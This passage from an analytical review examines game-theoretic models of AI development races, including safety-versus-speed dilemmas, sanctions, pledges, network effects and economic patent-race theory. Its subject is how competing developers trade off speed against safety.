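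At γ = 1, their formula gives the same long-race threshold as the corrected calculation above, because both multiply the conditionally safe developer's income against an unsafe rival by 1 − p_r, whether for its own risk or its rival's. Their supplementary analysis therefore shows how much the reversal depends on conditionally safe developers escaping setbacks.

This version addresses the objection that one developer's setback might also hurt its rival, but the payoffs still leave out harm to the public. It also leaves the payoff of two unsafe developers unchanged, which makes sense if a single disaster strikes both at once. If each could have a separate setback that also brought down the other, each would keep its earnings only with probability (1 − p_r)². The collective threshold in a very long race would then be about 29% instead of 49%. At a risk of 40%, two unsafe developers would expect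 about 0.72 each, less than the 1.005 each that two safe ones would expect, so there would be no reason to encourage risk.

### Risk per race or risk per round

In all these comparisons, the setback probability depends on the share of rounds in which a developer is unsafe, not on the number of unsafe rounds. A developer that is always unsafe faces the same 60% risk whether it works for 67 rounds or 667,000. This lets Han and colleagues vary the length of the race while holding everything else constant, but it also makes a single round of unsafe work far less dangerous in a long race. An overall risk of 40% corresponds to a risk per round of about 0.8% in the 100-step race and less than one in a million in the million-step race.

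Suppose instead that each round of unsafe work carries a 1% risk of losing everything. An always-unsafe developer then has about a 49% chance of a setback over the 67 rounds it needs in a 100-step race. In a 1,000-step race it needs 667 rounds, and a setback is almost certain. Always-safe development would become risk-dominant at about 220 steps, when the prize per step is still more than ten times the step benefit. Races that count as short on the usual definition would therefore already favour safety. The reversal would not occur in a very long race, because unsafe developers would expect to keep almost nothing.

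The better assumption depends on why one race has more steps than another. Total risk should stay about the same if the extra steps only divide the same work more finely, but it should accumulate if they add work, with each extra step carrying its own chance of failure.

The size of the loss also matters. In the model, a setback takes away everything a developer has earned since the start, which is a severe penalty in a race with hundreds of thousands of rounds. Suppose a setback still had a 1% risk per round but cost a developer only its last 20 rounds of income. Unsafe developers would then lose about 18% of their income on average, however long the race lasted. That loss is below all the long-race thresholds at a detection probability of 10%, so unsafe development would spread, and developers would also earn more from it. A long race therefore favours safety if setbacks can ruin a company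 that has operated for years, but may not if they are more like product recalls.

### Selection and strategic choice

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) object to the evolutionary approach itself. They argue that Han and colleagues do not model the actors' strategic choices, and instead assume that natural selection can weed out unsafe developers. Stafford and Trager model competition between states, in which a leader can share technology with a follower in exchange for restraint. In their model, deploying a new technology always involves some risk, and failures affect other players.

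The part about weeding out is not quite fair, because selection in the model means imitating whatever pays, and in much of the short race that weeds out the safe developers. In the million-step race with only the two unconditional strategies, imitation and deliberate choice can disagree only when the setback probability is between about 54% and 58%. A developer that works out its best reply prefers to be unsafe against any rival below that range and safe against any rival above it, while imitation switches from favoring unsafe developers to favoring safe ones at 56%.

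In the 100-step race, by contrast, both outcomes are equilibria from about 67% to 99%, and which one the model predicts depends on imitation. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the results for short races.

Fernández Domingos and Han provide similar evidence for a larger set of strategies. They add developers who start unsafe and then copy their rival, and find that the strategies selection favours match the Nash equilibria of the same game. At low and intermediate risk, always-unsafe development and the new strategy are equilibria. At a maximum setback probability of 90%, conditional safety is the only equilibrium. The comparison covers one short game with a large prize, so it gives only indirect support for conclusions about the long race.

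Agreement with the Nash equilibria only partly answers the objection, because both methods choose from the same short list of strategies. None of these strategies lets a developer slow down because it is far ahead, or offer its rival a bargain. Stafford and Trager allow for such choices, and their actors accumulate knowledge that changes what each can credibly threaten or promise. A race of a million steps would offer many opportunities for such bargains.

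Their point that some risk always remains is easier to include in the model, where safe developers currently never have setbacks. If safe development carried a 10% risk of losing everything, the collective threshold in the long race would rise by about five percentage points, because safety would protect developers less for the same cost.

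## Many developers, networks, and penalties or pledges

All the thresholds so far come from races between two developers. Han and colleagues extend their model to races among N developers, drawn at random from the population. The fastest developers still share the prize, and everyone still splits the market in proportion to speed. A conditionally safe developer now turns unsafe if anyone in its group was unsafe in the previous round.

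### Why one unsafe developer is enough

Suppose five developers enter the 100-step race for a prize of 10,000. If all five are safe, each gets 20 per round in prize money. If one is unsafe, it finishes after 67 rounds and gets the whole prize, or 150 per round. Skipping safety multiplies its prize money per round by 7.5, compared with 3 in a race between two developers.

With two developers, risk dominance compares payoffs against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. With N developers, the number of safe rivals is equally likely to be anything from none to N − 1. A safe developer gets prize money in only one of these cases, when all its rivals are safe, and it then receives B/(NW) per round. An unsafe developer always gets a share. It receives sB/W if it is the only unsafe one, half as much if there is one other, a third if there are two others, and so on. Over all the cases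 this adds up to

(sB/W)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) = sH_N·B/W,

where H_N stands for the sum in brackets. After allowing for setbacks, safe development is risk-dominant in a short race when 1/N > (1 − p_r)sH_N, or

p_r > 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s).

N·H_N is 3 for two developers and about 11.4 for five. At a speed advantage of 1.5, these values give the earlier threshold of 78% for two developers and a threshold of 94% for five. N reflects how many ways safe developers have to split the prize, and H_N reflects how often an unsafe developer gets part of it.

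Han and colleagues attribute the increase to the greater chance that a larger group contains at least one unsafe developer. If a fifth of the population is unsafe, 36% of pairs include an unsafe developer, compared with 67% of groups of five. At a setback probability of 90%, and ignoring income, safe development has the higher payoff in pairs once about 18% of the population is safe, but in groups of five about 87% must be safe. A race that was well inside the compliance zone with two developers is therefore in the dilemma zone with five.

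Under Han and colleagues' formula, the compliance zone shrinks with more developers, to about six percentage points with five and one point with twenty. It does not disappear, although they say it does. Conditional safety does not help here either, because the threshold for a conditionally safe developer is the same.

Slowing unsafe developers also helps less when more developers are racing. With five developers, cutting the speed advantage from 1.5 to just above 1 would lower the risk-dominance threshold only from 94% to 91%, because even a tiny advantage is enough to win the whole prize.

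The collective threshold, by contrast, stays at 33% however many developers there are, because each gets 1/N of the prize whether all are safe or all are unsafe. This threshold counts only what developers earn. If each unsafe developer has an independent 30% chance of a setback, the chance of at least one setback is 51% with two unsafe developers and 83% with five. Both races fall in the model's innovation zone, although the public faces more accidents in the larger one.

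### More developers in a long race

In a long race, developers earn mostly market income, and the total is the same however many of them share it. Each still pays its own safety cost, c, so N safe developers together pay Nc per round out of a shared income of b. With no detection, the collective threshold in a very long race is Nc/b. Han and colleagues note that safety can give developers the higher payoff only if b exceeds Nc. With the usual step benefit of 4 and safety cost of 1, four safe developers would just break even and five would lose money, whatever the risk of a setback. Han and colleagues set the step benefit at 6 for their simulations of five developers.

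With that step benefit and no detection, their equations give the following thresholds for always-safe and always-unsafe developers:

| Developers | Short race, collective | Short race, risk-dominance | Very long race, collective | Very long race, risk-dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 78% | 33% | 48% |
| 3 | 33% | 88% | 50% | 68% |
| 5 | 33% | 94% | 83% | 99% |
| 10 | 33% | 98% | Safety never pays | Safety never spreads |

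Adding developers makes unsafe development more common in both short and long races. In a short race, only the upper threshold rises, so the dilemma zone widens and developers as a group lose from unsafe development over a wider range of risks. In a long race, both thresholds rise, and the zone stays about 15 to 18 percentage points wide with up to five developers. Developers as a group mostly gain from the increase in unsafe development in this case, because safety has become too burdensome for them.

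The long-race result depends heavily on the assumption of a fixed market. If each new developer brought in its own customers, so that b grew in proportion to N, the collective threshold would not change. The assumption fits companies selling near-identical products to the same buyers better than companies opening up new uses.

Han and colleagues also find that the reversed dilemma, in which developers are safer than their own earnings justify, covers a wider range with more developers. Without detection, the threshold for conditional safety is c/b, or 17%, for any number of developers, while the collective threshold rises from 33% with two developers to 83% with five. This result again assumes that conditionally safe developers can skip safety work without risking a setback. If they face that risk, their threshold equals the collective threshold for any number of developers, and this form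 of the reversal disappears.

The larger model also treats detection differently. To simplify the calculation, Han and colleagues assume that all the unsafe developers in a race are caught together or not at all. At a detection probability of 30%, a group of unsafe developers loses 30% of its income, compared with 9% in the two-developer model. Differences between their two-developer and five-developer charts therefore reflect both the number of developers and stricter detection.

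### Races on a network

Companies compete with particular rivals, not ones drawn at random. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu and colleagues place developers on networks, where linked developers race against each other and can copy each other. They compare the 100-step race with the million-step race, and every developer is either always safe or always unsafe.

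Cimpeanu and colleagues study three kinds of population. In a well-mixed population of 100 developers, everyone is linked to everyone, as in the original model. In a square lattice of 1,024, each developer has four neighbours. In a scale-free network of 1,000, most developers have only a few links, and a few, called hubs, have very many. Developers in the scale-free network also average four links, so any difference from the lattice comes mainly from how unevenly the links are spread. The scale-free networks are built in two ways. In one, each new developer is more likely to link to developers who already have many links. In the other, each new developer links to both ends of an existing link, which creates many groups of three developers who all compete with one another.

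Each developer adds up its payoffs from all its races and then may copy a neighbour. The intensity of selection is 1, ten times the value in the original study's main simulations, so in a short race, whether a developer copies a neighbour depends almost entirely on which of them has the higher payoff. The results for scale-free networks are averages over ten networks of each type, with 25 runs on each.

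A lattice gives almost the same results as a well-mixed population, except that in the short race a little safe development appears near the top of the dilemma zone. Using eight neighbours instead of four makes no real difference. Scale-free networks reduce unsafe development over much of the dilemma zone, and those with many triangles reduce it further. The reduction is greatest at setback probabilities of about 65% to 78%, and there is little or none near the bottom of the zone. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that short races need less regulation on such networks but still need some.

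In the long race, scale-free networks have the opposite effect and increase unsafe development. They do so where unsafe development gives developers the higher average payoff, which shrinks the reversed dilemma, but sometimes also where developers would do better if all were safe.

The payoffs suggest why. In the short race at a setback probability of 60%, an unsafe hub with 50 links to safe neighbours earns a total of about 3,000 per round, but this falls to about 1,500 once its neighbours copy it. A safe hub whose neighbours copy it earns about 2,550. Hubs therefore tend to do best with the strategy that earns more when their neighbours also use it, which is safe development in the dilemma of a short race and unsafe development in the reversed dilemma of a long race.

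A safe hub also doesn't need many safe neighbours at the start. With only five out of 50, it earns about 340, more than any developer with four links could earn. Its neighbours copy it because its many links give it a higher total, even though it earns less per race than they do.

The result depends on developers copying whoever earns the most in total. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of links, as if every link were costly to maintain, scale-free networks behave much like lattices. The finding applies to AI companies only if smaller ones copy the largest companies' safety practices because those companies are large, regardless of how profitable the practices are in each market.

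### Committed developers at the hubs

Cimpeanu and colleagues then make some developers always develop safely, whatever they earn, starting with the best-connected. In the short race with a 50% setback probability, unsafe development falls sharply as these hubs convert. Converting developers with a medium number of links adds less, and the effect soon levels off. Converting the same top 10% in reverse order, starting with the least connected of them, does not produce the sharp fall. In a well-mixed population, converting 10% of developers barely affects the rest at this intensity of selection.

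At a setback probability of 10%, unsafe development benefits developers more than safe development in a short race, and a few committed hubs reduce it only gradually. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore suggest targeting hubs when the risk is unknown, since this helps a lot if the risk is moderate and has little downside if it is low.

The long race is far more sensitive to committed developers. A single one at the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, is usually enough to make everyone safe. At a setback probability of 30% and a detection probability of 60%, developers earn about 12% more when all are safe. But safe development would have prevailed anyway in a well-mixed population with these values, so the committed hub mainly undoes a problem the network created. At a setback probability of 10%, the same hub leaves developers with about 13% less than they would earn if all were unsafe. The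 suggestion to target hubs under uncertainty is therefore much better supported for short races than for long ones.

Two kinds of extra help for the committed developers each produced only slight further improvements in the short race. One gave a tenth of the hubs the payoff of a win at twice the safe speed. The other raised their payoffs so much that neighbours would always copy them.

### Sanctions that slow a rival down

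Hubs in these simulations influence others only by example. In their 2021 study of incentives, Han and colleagues let safe developers act directly against unsafe ones by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. A sanctioning developer is always safe. If its rival is unsafe in the first round, the sanctioning developer slows the rival by *d* steps and itself by *a* steps in every round from then on. All the published results on these sanctions, and on the rewards and pledges below, are for the 100-step race with a prize of 10,000.

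Suppose first that the sanction slows both developers equally, so a = d. If the slowdown is at least as large as the speed advantage, s, neither developer makes further progress and nobody wins the prize. Sanctioning then risk-dominates always-unsafe development when p_r > 1 − 1/s. This is also the collective threshold, so there is no dilemma zone when only these two strategies are compared.

With a smaller equal sanction, the unsafe developer still wins, but the race takes r = (W − a)/(s − a) rounds. The condition becomes

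p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

For a speed advantage of 1.5, this gives:

| Slowdown of each developer | Rounds until the unsafe developer wins | Risk-dominance threshold for sanctioning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 72% |
| 1 | 198 | 60% |
| 1.5 or more | Never | 33% |

Han and colleagues write that the condition is easier to meet when r is smaller, but the formula and their advice to use the strongest possible sanction both imply that it is easier to meet when r is larger.

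At a slowdown of 1, the sanctioning developer stops its own work completely and still loses the race. The sanction works by making the winner wait three times as long, which lowers the winner's payoff because the model averages payoffs per round. If developers cared about total payoffs, an equal slowdown would have almost no effect unless it stopped the unsafe developer altogether.

Always-safe developers also weaken the sanctioning system. They behave exactly like sanctioning developers as long as nobody is unsafe, so they can spread by chance. Once they are common, unsafe developers can return. In the part of the dilemma zone where sanctions work, Han and colleagues find a cycle from unsafe to sanctioning to always-safe developers and back to unsafe.

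### When a good sanction does harm

A sanction can do more when it slows the developer imposing it much less than its target. In one example from the group's later work, a sanction slows the unsafe developer by 1 step per round and the safe developer imposing it by only 0.3. The safe developer then advances at 0.7 steps per round and the unsafe one at 0.5, so the safe developer wins the whole prize after about 142 rounds, with an average payoff of about 72 per round.

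At a setback probability of 60%, sanctioning spreads easily and raises the average payoff as much as costless regulation would. Sanctioning also spreads at 10%, because a sanctioning developer still earns slightly more against an unsafe rival than two unsafe developers earn each. With an intensity of selection of 1, the equations predict that about 1% of developers are unsafe, compared with almost 100% without sanctions. The same sanction therefore raises the average payoff by about 20 per round in the dilemma zone and lowers it by about 18 in the innovation zone.

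Han and colleagues call the second effect over-regulation, again judging by developers' earnings alone.

The results for sanctions should not be applied to long races, where delay barely reduces an unsafe developer's income because the market pays in every round. Income there depends on relative speed, and slowing both developers by the same amount increases the faster one's relative advantage. With no detection, slowing both by 0.5 would raise an unsafe developer's income against a safe rival from 2.4 to 2.67 per round and lower the safe developer's from 0.6 to 0.33. A sanction that slows both developers equally would therefore backfire in a long race, even if it helps in a short one.

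It is doubtful that even the sanction that takes little from the developer imposing it would help in a very long race. It would lower the risk-dominance threshold from 64% to about 36% if the slowed developer still faced the full risk of a setback. But in the 2021 study, only an unsafe developer that wins or ties can have a setback. Under that rule, the threshold would rise to about 67%, because a sanction that makes an unsafe developer lose the race also protects it from a setback.

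### Rewards for safe rivals

Instead of slowing unsafe rivals, developers could speed up safe ones by sharing knowledge or staff. A rewarding developer is always safe and adds g steps per round to the speed of a safe rival, while losing a steps per round itself. In a short race, Han and colleagues find that rewarding is risk-dominant over always-unsafe development when

p_r > 1 − (1 + g − a)/(3s).

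Rewards lower the threshold only if the speed the recipient gains (g) is greater than the speed the giver loses (a), whereas sanctions can help even when they slow both developers equally. In one example from the study, a reward speeds up the recipient by 3 steps per round and slows the giver by 1.5. Two developers who reward each other then advance at 2.5 steps per round, faster than unsafe developers, and the threshold falls from 78% to 44%.

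A reward of this kind adds to the total speed of development. This is plausible for shared knowledge, which the giver keeps, but less so for staff, who can work in only one place.

Developers that give rewards remain rare in the simulations, because an always-safe developer can accept the extra speed, give nothing back and win. They still promote safety, because they displace unsafe developers before always-safe ones replace them. Because they are replaced, rewards also do no harm at low risk, where the population earns more if most developers are unsafe. There, unsafe developers in turn replace the always-safe ones, and the population ends up mostly unsafe.

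Within the dilemma zone, sanctions reduce unsafe development at least as much as rewards do, except when rewards are costly but their effect is much larger than their cost. When both are available, sanctioning prevails over rewarding. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is known to be high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

### Pledges with penalties for breach

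A regulator that cannot estimate the risk might let developers choose whether to commit to safety. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, by the same group, two developers can pledge before the race to be safe throughout, and the pledge takes effect only if both agree. Either the rival or an institution slows down a developer that breaks the pledge, while a developer that never pledged can be unsafe without penalty.

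In the model where rivals impose the penalties, a developer can follow one of five strategies. It can refuse to pledge and always act safely, or refuse and always act unsafely. It can pledge and then act unsafely anyway. It can also pledge and keep its word, either punishing rivals who break their pledges or not. Developers using either of these last two strategies act unsafely if their rival refuses to pledge.

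This last feature matters most, because when a pledging developer meets one that openly refuses, both are unsafe and earn the same, so the refuser gains no lead. Two pledging developers earn what two safe ones do, less any cost of making the pledge. Ignoring that cost, pledging is risk-dominant over open refusal whenever two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones, which is the case above the collective threshold of about 34%. Each developer's choice between pledging and refusing then depends on the same comparison that determines what is best for the group, and nobody needs to estimate the risk on their behalf.

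The penalty is meant to deter developers from breaking their pledges. At a setback probability of 60%, a developer that breaks its pledge earns about 61 per round against a pledging rival that doesn't punish, compared with 51 if it keeps its word. If the rival punishes it, even with a sanction that slows both developers by 1, it earns about 22.

Simulations with an intensity of selection of 1 are consistent with this reasoning. At low risk, openly unsafe developers prevail, so there is none of the over-regulation that sanctions alone cause when punishing does little harm to the punisher. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, developers that pledge and punish prevail, and at higher risk most developers are safe. Some cheats survive when punishing does a lot of harm to the punisher.

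Penalties imposed by an institution have similar effects. Slowing every unsafe developer by 1, regardless of any pledge, also suppresses unsafe development when risk is low, whereas penalising only broken pledges does not. A smaller penalty of 0.5 leaves a cheat no slower than a safe developer, and the researchers find that it promotes safety less in the dilemma zone.

The model makes pledges look easier than they would be in practice. In the model, everyone learns of a breach after one round, and a developer that has pledged can switch to unsafe development as soon as a rival refuses to pledge. Developers that openly refuse are also left completely free, which a regulator concerned about harm to the public might not accept.

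The study covers only pairs and leaves larger groups to future work, but the payoffs of the N-developer model allow a rough extension. If a pledge lapsed for everyone as soon as one developer refused, the risk-dominance threshold for pledging over refusal in a short race would stay at the collective threshold of about 33%, even with five developers. Safety would still be fragile, because if a fifth of the population refused, only about a third of groups of five would have a pledge in force, and every developer in the other groups would be unsafe.

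## Patent races with one stage and with several

In the models described so far, a developer keeps racing however far behind it falls, but in economists' models of patent races, a company can give up. Companies pay for research until one of them makes a discovery and takes the prize, and they earn nothing before then. Working faster costs money but endangers no one. Whether rivals keep competing once one is ahead depends partly on how many stages the race has.

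### Why a tiny head start can be enough

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues set out to connect two opposite results from earlier models. In some models, past research did not affect a company's current chance of success, so no company could be ahead and all of them competed to the end. In others, a fixed amount of work guaranteed the discovery, and rivals gave up as soon as one company had the slightest lead. They show that a slight lead can make rivals give up at once even when luck plays a part.

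In their first model, a company's chance of making the discovery grows with the time it has spent on research. Companies can't vary their effort, and a company that stops can't rejoin the race. A company working alone would make a profit, but two companies that both kept going until one made the discovery would lose money.

Suppose the prize is 100 and research costs 20 a year. A company needs two years of groundwork and then, on average, two more years to make the discovery. On average, a company working alone spends 80 and makes a profit of 20. If two companies start together, the first discovery comes after three years on average, so each spends 60 for an even chance of the prize and loses 10 on average.

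If one of them has a one-month head start, the other never enters the race, although it would have had about a 48% chance of winning. A company with about six months of work behind it has 18 months of groundwork left, which will cost 30, and can expect to earn 30 from the contest that follows. From then on, it has no reason to leave even if its rival stays. The leader reaches this point first. The follower would still lose money by staying, and it knows the leader won't leave, so it quits. Before then, both are losing money, but both can foresee this outcome. The leader therefore has a reason to hold on, while the follower, if it entered, would be paying for research that it is going to abandon.

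The follower could try to reverse the roles by announcing that it will continue whatever happens. If the leader believed this, it would quit. Fudenberg and colleagues rule out such threats by requiring that every plan still be the company's best choice when it has to act, a condition called subgame perfection.

### How a second stage can restore competition

The argument fails if the follower can overtake the leader while the race is still on, which is called leapfrogging. In the one-stage model, a follower that got lucky would win and end the race. In the second model of Fudenberg and colleagues, a company must first make a preliminary invention and then turn it into a patentable design. A less experienced company may complete the first stage first and take the lead, and everyone learns of it immediately.

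Suppose each stage takes a company two years on average, no matter how long it has already worked on it. The first stage costs 22 a year, the second costs 20 a year, and the prize is again 100. A company alone in the second stage expects to earn 60 after that stage's costs, and two companies there expect to earn 30 each. When one company completes the first stage, the other quits, because continuing would lose it 7 on average. The company that completes the first stage first therefore expects to earn 60. Each company expects to spend 22 on the first stage for an even chance at that 60, which leaves an expected profit of 8, so both enter. If neither ever quit, each would lose 3 on average.

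In this example, time already spent gives no advantage, so a head start has no effect. Fudenberg and colleagues also analyse a case where experience helps in the first stage but not in the second. Depending on the costs and chances of success, the follower may then quit at the start, compete for a limited time, or continue unless the leader completes the first stage early. The follower may stop after a limited time because an experienced leader no longer quits when overtaken. If the follower overtakes it late in the first stage, the two still have to compete in the second.

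A second stage makes competition possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and colleagues add that the first stage resembles a complete race if companies can vary their effort and whoever completes that stage faces no further competition. A small head start may then decide the first stage from the beginning.

### Catching up unseen

A company can leapfrog its rival without luck if companies learn of each other's progress late. In the third model, a company must take a fixed number of steps to win. In each period it can take no steps, one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost of one, and it sees its rival's choice only afterwards. If both companies finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins. If they have gone equally far, each has an even chance of winning.

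A company two or more steps behind quits, because it would still be behind after its best effort. A company one step behind can draw level if the leader takes only one step, which the leader will do if it expects the follower to quit. Each therefore randomizes its choice. With a prize of 100, a cost of 6 for one step and a cost of 15 for two, a leader that needs one more step takes a single step 30% of the time, and a follower that needs two quits 82% of the time.

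The number of steps left matters because a follower that catches up still faces an expensive sprint. In this example, a follower one step behind sometimes keeps competing if the leader needs five steps or fewer, but always quits if the leader needs six or more. Two level companies both sprint if they need six steps or fewer. Starting from six, each pays 45 for half the prize and makes a profit of 5, while a company working alone would take single steps and make 64. If they need more than six steps, they randomise among quitting, taking one step and taking two, and neither expects a profit.

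More steps therefore end competition sooner in this model, because they only increase the cost of catching up. The second stage in the previous model prolonged competition by giving the follower a chance to get lucky. The follower also quits at a smaller deficit if companies learn of each other's progress sooner, and with no delay, any lead is enough to make it quit.

### When the winner can ignore its rival

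*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) studies two players racing to a finishing line for a prize they can't share. In their model, the winner often behaves exactly as if it were alone. The rival affects the winner's behaviour only in the first stage of the race, if at all. Which player wins depends on factors such as how much each values the prize, how heavily each discounts the future, and how efficiently each makes progress.

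For example, suppose two players take turns in a race for a prize of 100, and advancing 1, 2 or 3 steps in one turn costs 10, 40 or 90. A player three steps from the finish can profitably complete the race in one turn, but a player four steps away can't. Once one player is within three steps of the finish and its rival is not, the rival has no reason to spend anything. The leader can then take three single steps for 30 and keep 70.

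If both players are five steps from the finish, the one whose turn it is jumps two steps at a cost of 40, because otherwise its rival would make the same jump. After that, it moves at its own pace. If the rival were six steps away instead, it would have to spend 90 to get within three steps and would gain only 70, so it would not try. The player at five could then take single steps all the way, unaffected by the rival.

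In this stricter sense, a decisive lead makes winning certain rather than likely. The leader wins without having to hurry because its rival can work out that further effort would be wasted.

### Why leaders work harder

In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers let progress depend on luck as well as effort. They find that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that both work harder as the gap between them narrows. Under certain conditions, the same holds in a related two-dimensional race.

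If effort is set aside and each step is equally likely to go to either developer, a one-step lead helps less in a longer race. A developer that needs one step when its rival needs two loses only if the rival takes the next two steps, so it wins with probability 0.75. If they need two and three steps, the race lasts at most four more steps, and the leader needs to take two of them. Its probability of winning is 11/16, or about 0.69. At nine and ten steps, it is only 0.59. The leader's advantage over even odds is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, because a small lead is more likely to be reversed by chance in a longer race.

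Now suppose the companies choose how much to spend on each step, and a company's chance of taking the step equals its share of their combined spending. This rule is simpler than a full model of research but brings out the same forces. With a prize of 100, and with each company choosing its best reply at every position, the results are:

| Steps needed by leader and follower | Leader's spending on next step | Follower's spending on next step | Leader's chance of winning the race | Chance if each step is a coin toss |
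|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 2 | 14 | 4.7 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.4 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 2 and 2 | 16 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 3 | 12 | 2.7 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 9 and 10 | 12 | 2.8 | 0.91 | 0.59 |

The second row shows why the leader spends more. If the follower takes the next step, both companies need one more, and each will spend 25 for an even chance of 100, so being level is worth only 25 to each. If the leader takes the next step, it wins 100 and avoids that expensive last contest, so it is 75 better off than if the follower had drawn level. The follower gains only 25 by taking the next step, because it would still have to compete in the last contest.

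Companies spend the most when they are level because the next step then makes the most difference to who wins. A follower two steps behind spends almost nothing, since even a success would leave it behind. *Racing Under Uncertainty* uses a continuous version of the Harris and Vickers model that allows unequal players, and it also finds that followers are discouraged in some cases.

The last two columns of the table move in opposite directions as the race gets longer. When each step is a coin toss, a one-step lead is worth less the more steps remain. When companies choose their effort, the lead remains worth about 0.9, because the follower reduces its effort at once and misses most of the chances to catch up that a long race offers. So a longer race helps a follower recover from a small early deficit only if the follower keeps trying.

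### What happens in the laboratory

People may not give up as readily as the theory assumes. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested the multi-stage model of Harris and Vickers in a laboratory experiment and found only limited support for it. Level competitors invested more as they neared the end, but investment rose with progress in general, so this may have had nothing to do with being level. The size of the gap mostly did not affect investment in the way the model predicted. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and a widening gap did not leave the leader as the only competitor still investing.

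*Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) shows that even a company with no rival should spend more as it nears the end of a project of known difficulty, because costs paid later have a lower present value. Without discounting, it would spend at a constant rate. People have little reason to discount over the length of a laboratory session, so discounting can explain at most part of what Zizzo found.

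More recent evidence fits the theory better. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired participants at random in races with no fixed end. They varied who started ahead and how far the players were from the target. Average effort was highest among level players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers, as Harris and Vickers predict. Those who started behind were less likely to win. Play also moved closer to the predicted equilibrium in the second half of the sessions, which suggests that people may need practice to recognise a hopeless position. Competitors in a one-off race for a single large prize would not get that practice.

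### Why the AI race model gives a different answer

In patent-race theory, a race with one stage can be over as soon as one company has a head start, but in the evolutionary model of Han and colleagues, a short race encourages developers to cut corners until the end. Part of the difference is that Han and colleagues use "short" to mean that the prize per step is large, and a larger prize makes patent races more intense too. In the example with delayed information, doubling the prize from 100 to 200 doubles the distance over which level companies sprint, from six steps to twelve. The substantive difference is in what happens after one competitor gets ahead.

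A follower in a patent race quits because staying costs money and brings in nothing until the end. In the 100-step AI race, a trailing developer still makes money in every round, so it would have no reason to leave even if the model allowed it. If unsafe behavior is never detected, a safe follower would lose money only if unsafe developers were more than three times as fast as safe ones.

Letting developers in the AI race react to who is ahead would not be enough to make the leader slow down. If an unsafe leader half a step ahead developed safely for one round while its rival remained unsafe, it would lose its lead. It could slow down without losing its lead only if the rival gave up.

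Patent-race models have no safety choice, so they don't show how an early end to competition would affect safety. In the 100-step AI race, a developer with no rival would earn 103 per round by being safe. It would earn 154 by being unsafe, before accounting for the risk of a setback, or about 62 if the probability of a setback were 60%. It would prefer safety whenever that probability exceeded about 33%, which is roughly the collective threshold. Driving out the rival at the start would therefore remove the dilemma of the short race. The benefit depends on how the developer gets its head start, because developers that begin level may cut corners to be the one that remains.

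It is also a strong assumption that companies can observe each other's progress. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, study companies that can either develop a product with an old technology or first look for a faster one. Suppose development takes ten years on average with the old technology, while finding the new one takes five years and using it another two. If both companies can see each other's progress, both look for the new technology, but when one finds it, the other returns to the old one. The switch gives the second company a 1 in 6 chance of winning, compared with 1 in 7 if it keeps searching. If the discovery is secret, the second company doesn't know to switch. Kim and Poggi find that companies conceal such discoveries when the prize is very large and the law gives strong protection to those who used a technology before someone else patented it.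 They assume that competing is always profitable, so no company in their model quits. But if large prizes also encourage secrecy in other races, followers in high-stakes races may not know that they are beaten.

### A race where quitting is no escape

A company that leaves a patent race loses nothing further, unless the winner's technology might cause a disaster for everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this point to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Investors usually have a reason to wait when a mistake would be costly and irreversible. The paper argues that waiting has effectively no value if a company that waits would suffer from its rival's mistake anyway.

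In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms share this danger, and each divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives.

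They also find a critical market size, above which firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. With fewer firms, they expect to gain. For example, suppose each firm is equally likely to win, the winner gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, and every firm loses 100 if there is one. The risk of catastrophe is 20% with one firm, 30% with two and 40% with three. A single firm expects a gain of 60, and two firms expect 5 each. Three firms expect a loss of 20 each, but if one of them stayed out, it would lose 30 on average from the risk created by the other two. So it joins, although all three would prefer that nobody raced. The critical number in this example lies between two and three.

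These results concern the number of firms and their resources, not who is ahead or how many steps remain. If progress accumulated as it does in the patent races, a follower with almost no chance of winning might still quit. Quitting wouldn't protect it from the shared danger, but it would save the cost of research.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, since each can do more safety work as well as develop faster. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk of catastrophe in a market with few competitors.

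Economists disagree about whether more competitors always make such races more dangerous. In Polborn's (2025) model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that each AI company races harder as more enter if the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each company instead adds its own fixed danger, each may slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

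Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think a single firm may be able to make the race safer by credibly committing to a slower pace, because its rivals would then have less to fear from slowing down and should do so too. Gan also finds that rivals can slow down in response, but only partly, so one firm's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

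## How large a lead settles the race

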